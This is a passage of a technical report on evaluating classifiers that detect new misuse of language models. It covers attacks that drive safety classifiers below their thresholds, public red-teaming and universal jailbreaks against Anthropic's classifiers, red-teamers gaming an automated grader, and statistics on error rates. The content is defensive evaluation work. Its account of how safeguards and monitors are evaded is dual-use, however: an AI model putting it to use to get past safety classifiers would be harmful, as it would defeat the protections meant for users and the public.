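| The attacker has full access to both classifiers | 11 of 20 prompts ended below both thresholds |
| The attacker has full access and also tries to keep disagreement small | The first classifier still flagged 14 of 20 prompts (70%) on one pair and 3 of 10 (30%) on another |

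The top two results come from the same 49 prompts and differ only in how many second classifiers Leong counted, so they don't show that knowing about the second classifier helps an attacker. A separate test measured whether attacks on one classifier also fooled another. The other classifier had flagged the prompt before the attack in 28 cases, and its score fell below the threshold in only 2 of them. Llama Guard did better. None of 50 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa moved a prompt's Llama Guard score from above the threshold to below it.

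Access to both classifiers made a large difference. The figure of 11 in 20 overstates the attack's success, because some prompts had low scores before the attack began. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers flagged at first, 6 (46%) ended below both thresholds. An alarm that requires a score of at least 0.5 from one of the classifiers would miss these 6.

Even this corrected figure is uncertain. The two classifiers were copies of one model saved at different stages of training, so two unrelated models might be harder to fool together. But Leong notes that the attack didn't make full use of access to both models, and a better attack might succeed more often.

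Trying to keep disagreement small can make the attack harder, because if the second classifier's score stays near 1, lowering the first classifier's score widens the gap. In 9 of the 14 failed attempts on the first pair, the first classifier's score ended at about 0.75 while the second stayed near 1. But two attempts succeeded even though the second classifier had initially scored the prompts at 0.99 and 1.00.

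The 70% failure rate gives a company little reassurance. In a repeat with 20 new prompts on the same pair, only 10 attempts failed. An attacker with full access can also stop trying to keep disagreement small if that doesn't help. The results for attackers who have full access and don't limit disagreement are therefore a better basis for planning.

All these tests concern peer disagreement. A company that compares one general classifier with several specific ones has less protection against disguised requests for a new harm. The specific classifiers already give these requests low scores, so the attacker only has to fool the general one. A second general classifier would help if the attacker could not fool both.

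### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting whether someone has tampered with a message is closely related to classifying the message correctly. If a detector is reliable against changes up to some size, then a classifier with no option to raise an alarm can be equally reliable against changes half that size.

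The proof shows how to build the classifier. Suppose a detector labels a certain message correctly. If an attacker replaces up to 20 words, the detector either still gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Now suppose an attacker replaces only 10 words. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the changed message. If there is no alarm, it uses the detector's label.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all messages that differ from the changed one by up to 10 words until it finds one that raises no alarm.
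3. It uses the detector's label for that message.

The search must succeed, because the original message is within 10 words and raises no alarm. Any message the search finds is at most 20 words from the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

The search is far too slow for practical use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to fill just 10 chosen positions. Tramèr argues that the result is still a useful check, because researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust even with unlimited computing time.

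Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors for images. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of a certain size, when the best existing classifier reached 30%. Such claims arose mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors with attacks designed for them.

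The theorem assumes that the detector doesn't change in response to the attack and that it judges each item separately. It also assumes that the size of the attacker's changes can be measured in a way that behaves like a distance. Counting replaced words meets this condition, but a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning, so a limit on replaced words would not cover paraphrasing.

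In the theorem, an alarm on an unchanged item counts as an error, so the theorem applies to disguised versions of requests that the system normally labels correctly, such as a new technique for a known harm. It doesn't apply to the original pet registry letter, where an alarm is correct.

### A guarantee based on disagreement

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting where disagreement does provide a guarantee, even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and the method. The algorithm trains a classifier on labelled examples, then receives a batch of unlabelled items, some or all of which an attacker may have chosen.

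Next, the algorithm looks for another classifier that fits the training examples equally well but disagrees with the first on many items in the batch. The algorithm abstains on those items, giving them no label, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees on more than a set share of the batch. The Detectron, described earlier, uses similar disagreement to test whether a whole batch has changed.

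With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels in the batch is at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

The same limit applies to the share of ordinary items on which the algorithm abstains. Here n is both the number of training examples and the number of items in the batch, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available classifiers are. It is the largest number of items that they can label in every possible combination.

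For d = 10, a million items and a 1% chance of failure, ε is about 2%. The guarantee would therefore allow about 20,000 wrong labels, so a new misuse pattern with 50 cases could pass unnoticed. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, so the formula can give a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The guarantee also assumes that the training examples are a random sample of ordinary items and that the correct label for any item never changes. A company that rewrites its policy would violate the second assumption. At least one of the available classifiers must also label every item correctly, including the attacker's.

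This result does not conflict with Tramèr's, because Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm receives the whole batch before it chooses where to abstain. Suppose an attacker finds one message that fools the classifier and sends 30,000 copies in a batch of a million. A detector that classifies each message separately would make the same mistake 30,000 times. The batch algorithm can find another classifier that fits the training data but labels the copies differently. The two classifiers disagree on 3% of the batch, above the 2% limit, so the algorithm abstains on all 30,000 copies. If the attacker sends only 1,000 copies, the disagreement is 0.1% and the algorithm may do nothing.

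The two guarantees also cover different attacks. Tramèr considers changes up to a fixed size and counts an item as safe only if the detector handles every such change. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any change, but their guarantee bounds only the share of errors across the batch.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares both settings and reports that Goldwasser and colleagues' method performed poorly with deep neural networks under strong attacks. The paper's own method, which also uses the batch and can abstain, reached 73.9% accuracy on small photographs that an attacker had altered slightly, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result. That comparison favours the new method, because abstaining on an altered photograph counts as a success.

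Unlike live blocking, an offline search for new misuse can use a whole day's traffic at once. It can also use a more capable classifier. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to want one by proving that, for some language models, no prompt filter can reliably catch harmful prompts if it uses much less computing power than the model. The model in the proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem doesn't show that such filters fail for every real model.

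### The cost of provoked false alarms

Attackers can also provoke false alarms. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* for guard models that read images and text, with success rates of up to 84%. In a search for new misuse, false alarms mainly add work for human reviewers. In the earlier example, reviewers had 1,040 incongruent messages to read, of which 40 were new misuse. This takes about 35 hours at two minutes per message. If an attacker adds 5,000 false alarms, the work rises to about 200 hours, and only one message in 151 is new misuse.

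If the reviewers still have time for only 1,040 messages and choose them at random, they will see about 7 of the 40 real cases. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but could remove real cases. A better response is to group similar alarms and limit how many from one account or group enter the queue. Reviewers should still sample the alarms left out, because an attacker could hide real misuse in a large group of harmless messages.

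### Which defences have evidence behind them

Some indirect evidence supports keeping the classifiers secret. In Leong's tests, attacks rarely fooled a second classifier that the attacker could not access, but they succeeded on nearly half of the eligible prompts when the attacker had access to both. The two experiments used different prompts and attacks, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much secrecy helps.

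An offline detector is easier to keep secret than one that blocks messages, because its alarms need not cause any visible change. When a live refusal includes a category, as refusals on Claude 5 models normally do, an attacker can learn which kind of classifier triggered it. But secrecy offers little protection if a company uses a guard model that anyone can download, because an attacker who guesses which model it is can test messages on a private copy.

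No one has tested rotation, in which the company regularly changes the second classifier, for this purpose. Leong tested secret factual questions that changed from session to session, but drew no conclusion from them about rotating classifiers. Tramèr also leaves open whether randomness helps, and notes that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

Suppose a company rotates among five second classifiers, choosing one at random for each message, and an attacker's message fools two of them. Each time the attacker sends it, the chance of an alarm is 60%. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one alarm is about 94%, but the chance that at least one attempt raises no alarm is about 78%. Rotation would therefore be more useful for identifying the account than for stopping every message.

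None of these studies directly tests rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make. These limits should slow down an attacker who has to try many versions of a message on the live system. They would do little against harmful tasks split across requests, since those in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark typically needed only seven. They also don't affect attackers who test messages on their own copy of a classifier.

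One of Leong's smaller experiments gives another reason to be cautious about rate limits. In ten runs of 500 rounds each, repeated changes to a prompt never brought GPT-4o-mini's score below 0.5. Nearly all of the drop in score came in the first 50 rounds, so a limit above 50 rounds would have made almost no difference. But Leong chose prompts with high initial scores, and borderline prompts might behave differently.

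Account-level evidence has the strongest support of the four, because Brown and colleagues tested it directly and it improved detection. But they assumed that the company can link all of a user's requests to that user. They cite a fraudulent employment scheme that OpenAI reported, in which the people involved may have used several accounts. Grouping similar conversations across accounts, as Anthropic does with Clio, could reveal some of these cases, but it would further reduce users' privacy.

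A company should test the complete system before relying on it, whatever combination it chooses. Its testers should have full access to every classifier and try all three kinds of evasion. The company can record how many hours they need to succeed. Testing with a fixed set of old attacks would repeat the mistake that Tramèr found behind most of the 14 image detectors.

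## Measuring false positives and false negatives

Any test of an incongruence detector needs to define what counts as an error. The detector is meant to find conversations that are both harmful and new. If it flags an ordinary password-stealing message because the password classifier missed it, the flag is correct about harm but is a false positive for novelty.

### How the definition changes the error rates

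Suppose a million conversations consist of 100 cases of new misuse, 4,900 known harms and 995,000 harmless conversations. The specific classifiers miss 600 of the known harms. The detector raises 1,560 alarms: 75 on new misuse, 490 on known harms that the specific classifiers missed, and 995 on harmless conversations. The table shows its error rates under three definitions of what it should find. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

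| What the detector should find | Correct alarms | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and new | 75 | 0.15% | 25% | 5% |
| Harmful, and either new or missed by the specific classifiers | 565 | 0.10% | 19% | 36% |
| Harmful | 565 | 0.10% | 89% | 36% |

The same alarms can therefore give a false-negative rate of 19%, 25% or 89%. The 89% rate is unfair because it counts as misses the known harms that a specific classifier already recognises, for which the detector should not raise an alarm. The definition that gives 19% suits a company that wants to repair its classifiers, since it includes known harms that those classifiers miss. Only the definition "harmful and new", which gives 25%, measures whether the method finds new misuse.

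The rates also depend on whether the tester counts conversations or patterns. Suppose the 100 new cases belong to 20 patterns with five cases each. A detector that catches 75 cases might catch some cases of every pattern, or all the cases of 15 patterns and none of the other five. If it missed each case independently with 25% probability, it would miss all five cases of a pattern only about one time in 1,000. But cases of one pattern share a purpose and often wording, so a classifier that misses one will probably miss others. A reviewer may need only a few cases to recognise a pattern, so a study should report both counts.

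The tester should also fix the list of categories before the test begins, because the pet registry letter no longer counts as new once the company adds a category for it.

### Why most alarms are false

New misuse is rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If r is the base rate, d the share of new misuse that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, then

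Precision = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The table applies the formula to a million conversations with 100 cases of new misuse, of which the detector catches 75. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.7% | 336 hours |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 7% | 36 hours |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 13% | 19 hours |
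| 0.01% | about 100 | 43% | 6 hours |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 13,000 harmless conversations. Catching more of the new misuse would improve precision much less than reducing false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that caught all 100 cases would have a precision of only 9%.

Precision on a benchmark can be misleading for the same reason. If half of the test conversations were new misuse, a detector with a 75% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of almost 99%, compared with 0.7% on the traffic above.

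### Why misses are hard to count

Reviewers can measure precision by reading the flagged conversations, but the missed cases are among the unflagged ones, which nobody reads. With a 1% false-positive rate, the detector leaves about 990,000 conversations unflagged, including the 25 cases it missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.25 missed cases on average and would have a 78% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 112,000 conversations, which would take more than 3,700 hours.

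Finding no misses in the sample does not show that the false-negative rate is low. When a random sample of n items contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on their true share is roughly 3/n. For a sample of 10,000 conversations, that limit is 0.03%, so the unflagged traffic could still contain almost 300 missed cases. Since the detector caught 75, its false-negative rate could be anything from 0% to about 80%.

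### Other ways to estimate misses

Testers can withhold a known category, such as fake shops, from the specific classifiers' training and count how many fake-shop requests raise an alarm. They should remove the category from the general classifier's training too, but this may be impossible if that classifier is a language model already trained on web pages about fake shops. The test will then probably overestimate how well the detector finds new misuse. The test may also underestimate detection of more distinctive new harms if the remaining specific classifiers classify many fake-shop requests as fake investments.

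Planted test cases do not need an existing category. Testers write examples of misuse that no category covers and mix them with ordinary traffic. Because they know where the examples are, they can measure every stage, including whether reviewers recognise the pattern. But they can plant only misuse they have thought of, and their examples may be shorter and clearer than real conversations. Both problems make the detector look better than it is. Asking people who have not seen the category list to write the examples may help.

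Stratified sampling concentrates review on the unflagged conversations most likely to be misses. Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations have general classifier scores just below the threshold and contain 15 of the 25 missed cases. Reviewers read 8,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 970,000. They should find about six missed cases among the 8,000. Because they read 40% of the conversations near the threshold, each case they find there represents 2.5, which gives the correct estimate of 15.

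However, the reviewers have only a 2% chance of finding any of the 10 cases with lower scores, so they will usually estimate the total at 15 instead of 25. If they find one, it counts as 485 cases and raises the estimate to about 500. The method is correct on average, but a single study will usually undercount the misses that the general classifier scores lowest.

Red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system, can find weaknesses that a random sample would almost never reveal. It measures the effort needed to find a weakness, but it doesn't measure the false-negative rate because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of misuse. Most red-teaming starts from a list of forbidden questions, but to test an incongruence detector, the testers would have to invent harms that no category covers.

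When victims, journalists or other companies report misuse, a company can also check whether its detector flagged the conversations involved at the time. If it flagged 15 of 20 reported cases, the estimated detection rate is 75%. This estimate is probably too high if misuse that people notice is also easier for a classifier to recognise. It can also change for years, because some cases are discovered late.

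### How Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its weapons classifiers with held-out attacks, red-teaming and real traffic. These tests measured whether the classifiers blocked known harms, not whether they found new ones, but they show how strongly the choice of test affects the result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested two main systems.

| | Prototype | Improved system |
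|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | About 183 active red-teamers with ten forbidden questions | Automated jailbreaks, including 5,681 held-out attempts |
| Result | None of 113 submitted attacks answered all ten questions | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to below 5% |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
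| Added compute | Not given | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it refused 44% of requests, which would make a product unusable. The improved system had a low refusal rate but lacked the prototype's red-teaming record. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider subject, its false-positive rate was about 1.74% on real traffic, but red-teamers had not specifically targeted that version. A study should therefore measure false negatives and false positives on the same system at the same threshold.

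The number of hours spent red-teaming is also an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' reports of their hours. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

The held-out attacks used techniques and text transformations that the researchers had left out of data augmentation, the step that rewrites the classifiers' training examples in different forms. Like the jailbreak experiments described earlier, tests with these attacks covered new ways to request known harms.

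How the testers collect attacks also affects the success rate. For the automated test, the researchers discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training. Claude without classifiers failed to block 86% of the rest. It failed to block only about 14% of a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to disguise them. The tests also used different standards for a harmful answer, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

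The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on only 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, where harmless and harmful requests are most alike.

### What later public testing added

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude guarded by the new classifiers. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

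If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had succeeded. The result does not show that the prototype was equally weak, because the classifiers and questions were different. Participants also had advantages over real attackers, because an automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test.

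### Results for the 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues' final system starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of real traffic reached the separate classifier.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts, assuming discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate.

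| System | High-risk weaknesses | Red-team queries | Weaknesses per million queries | 95% interval | Real traffic refused | Compute, with the older system as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

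The saving in compute is clear, but the ranking of the systems by weaknesses is uncertain because the intervals overlap widely. If the older and final systems had the same true rate, the final system would still do at least this much better by chance about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because one skilled tester can send thousands of related queries, and some tests used different questions and payments.

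The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. Anthropic describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in the paper, it is the share of all queries, harmful or not, that the system would have refused. The older system in the same comparison would have refused 0.073%, so the drop from that system is only about 32%. The final system would also have refused slightly more traffic than the other two newer designs.

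Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The cascade's paid red-teaming programme also found no attack that got every question answered in enough detail. However, experts outside that programme later used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks, which is a reason for caution about the final system's result.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

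A false-positive rate measured on one kind of harmless text may not apply to another. Leong tested this with the monitor mentioned earlier, which checks for changes in the distribution of DeBERTa's scores rather than for single harmful messages.

Leong set the monitor's threshold on prompts from one collection, then tested the monitor on a mixture of that collection, general conversations, programming requests, creative writing and longer dialogues. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using a representative mixture. These rates count alarms over stretches of traffic, not individual messages.

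Creative writing prompts caused most of the problems. DeBERTa scored 62% of them as unsafe, and Leong removed the flagged ones before testing the monitor. The remaining creative prompts still had a different pattern of scores from the original collection. Some of the flagged prompts may have been harmful, so DeBERTa wrongly flagged at most 62% of the creative prompts.

A general classifier that often flags harmless fiction could swamp an incongruence detector with false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of a million messages were harmless stories and the general classifier flagged 62% of them. The specific classifiers would be unlikely to flag those stories, so reviewers could receive 6,200 false alarms from fiction alone. A study should therefore report false-positive rates separately for fiction, code, different languages and other common traffic.

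Leong's test used one classifier and a constructed mixture of 3,768 prompts, so it does not show how large the effect would be on live traffic. After filtering, only about 2% of the mixture was programming requests. Another monitor, which adds up small changes over time, raised false alarms almost constantly in one run but had a false-alarm rate of 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not reconcile the two results and drew no conclusion about that monitor's reliability.

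Resetting a threshold can also hide misuse. With a higher threshold, the monitor catches fewer real changes. If a new scam is already common in the sample used to reset the threshold, the monitor may also treat the scam as normal. A company should therefore check the sample for misuse and measure the detection rate again after each reset.

### Confidence intervals for small samples

If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would include the true value. Small studies have wide intervals. In the example of later discovery, 15 detections in 20 cases give an interval of roughly 53% to 89%. A study would need about 290 independent cases to estimate a detection rate near 75% to within 5 percentage points.

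A measured error rate of zero needs an interval too. One of Leong's change detectors raised no false alarms on 40 harmless streams, but the interval for its false-alarm rate extended up to 8.8%. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would also raise none on 40 streams about 13% of the time.

When misuse is rare, uncertainty about the false-positive rate also makes precision very uncertain. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 harmless conversations. The estimated rate is 0.1%, with an interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. For the traffic in the base-rate example, precision could then be from about 4% to 14%, even if the detection rate were known exactly.

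These calculations assume independent cases. If testers make 200 examples by changing a few words in five scam letters, the results may be little more informative than those from five examples. Leong gives a similar warning about an experiment in which 14 detections came from repeated samples of the same 22 attacks. One way to account for this is to resample whole patterns instead of single messages when calculating the interval.

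Intervals also cannot correct for tuning a system on its test data. When Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that minimised successful attacks on the test set. This probably had little effect on the best pair, because equal weights worked almost as well. In Leong's main experiment, the prompts used to check for false alarms were also among those used to set the threshold. A study of incongruence should choose its threshold on one set of patterns and report results on another.

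### Errors in automated grading

Large tests usually use a language model to judge the results, and its mistakes affect the measured error rates. In the prototype's red-teaming programme, Sharma and colleagues collected answers from a model without safeguards and had a language model turn them into a list of expected details. Another model then scored each participant's answer against the list. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers.

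Participants learned to exploit this scoring. Some reworded dangerous questions as harmless ones, while others obtained very long answers that happened to mention many details on the list. The researchers concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grader rather than got past the classifiers. In such cases, the grader makes the safeguards look worse than they are.

A grader can also miss harmful answers. In the public test, Anthropic's grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader with a model that did not refuse, and with extra steps to decode disguised answers, would have changed 0.26% of all grading results. This share is small, but it could matter when only a few attacks succeed.

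The rule for counting an attack as successful can have a similar effect. In one of their automated tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the response at any point. They note that this may undercount successful attacks, because a user might have received useful information before the flag.

If testers know a grader's error rates, they can correct its results with a standard formula:

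True share = (g − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here g is the share of items that the grader labels harmful, f is the grader's false-positive rate and m is its false-negative rate. If the grader labels 6% of answers harmful, with f at 1% and m at 10%, the true share of harmful answers is about 5.6%.

The correction fails when the target is extremely rare. Suppose a grader with a 1% false-positive rate searches the sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations for missed cases. It will wrongly label about 100 conversations as misses, but the sample contains only 0.25 real misses on average. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimate of f would be 40 times as large as the share of real misses that the testers want to measure.

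People therefore need to check every case that the grader labels as new misuse and a random sample of the others. The grader should also use a different model from the general classifier. Otherwise, the grader will probably miss many of the same cases, and the measured false-negative rate will be too low.

### Applying the UK AI Security Institute's principles

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for reporting the results.

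An incongruence detector might be required to show reviewers at least three cases of any new scam that 50 or more accounts attempt within a month. This is easier to test than a general promise to find new misuse. AISI also recommends stating which attackers the requirement covers and any assumptions about them. An incongruence detector is most useful as what AISI calls a maintenance safeguard, which helps keep other safeguards effective over time.

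AISI recommends combining several kinds of evidence and asking outsiders to gather or assess some of it. Outside testers would be especially useful because a company's own staff may plant only the kinds of misuse that its existing categories suggest. Reassessment also matters because each added category changes what counts as new.

The principles do not set a passing threshold, but AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to choose one. Developers estimate how much effort attackers need to evade the safeguards, then use a risk model to estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent. After release, they keep checking the risk through repeated tests or payments for reported jailbreaks. Choosing a threshold this way is harder for new misuse, because nobody can reliably estimate the number of attackers or the damage for a harm that has not been identified.

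### What a study should report

A study of this method should also compare the detector with a simpler one that sends reviewers the conversations with the highest scores from the general classifier. If both find the same number of new patterns for the same amount of reviewing, the specific classifiers add nothing to the search. The minimum set of figures below should include this comparison.

| What to report | Why it matters |
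|---|---|
| The definition of "new", with the category list and its date | The same alarm can be correct under one definition and false under another |
| The numbers of new patterns and cases, how testers obtained them, and whether the general classifier trained on similar ones | Familiar examples make detection look easier |
| Detection rates for cases and patterns, with 95% intervals | A detector can catch most cases and still miss whole patterns |
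| Separate counts of misses that the general classifier rejected and misses that a specific classifier accepted | The two errors need different repairs |
| Alarm rates for known harms and for each main type of harmless traffic | An overall average can hide a problem with fiction or one language |
| Alarms per million conversations, precision at several stated base rates, and reviewing hours | These figures show whether reviewers could handle the alarms |
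| New patterns found by reviewing the highest general scores for the same number of hours | This measures what the specific classifiers add |
| The data used to set each threshold | Tuning on the test data makes results look better |
| The grader's error rates and the agreement between human reviewers | Wrong labels change every other figure |
| Results against testers with full access, including their hours and number of attempts | A failure to find weaknesses means little without the effort behind it |
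| Added compute and delay | A detector that costs too much to run on all traffic will miss whatever it does not check |
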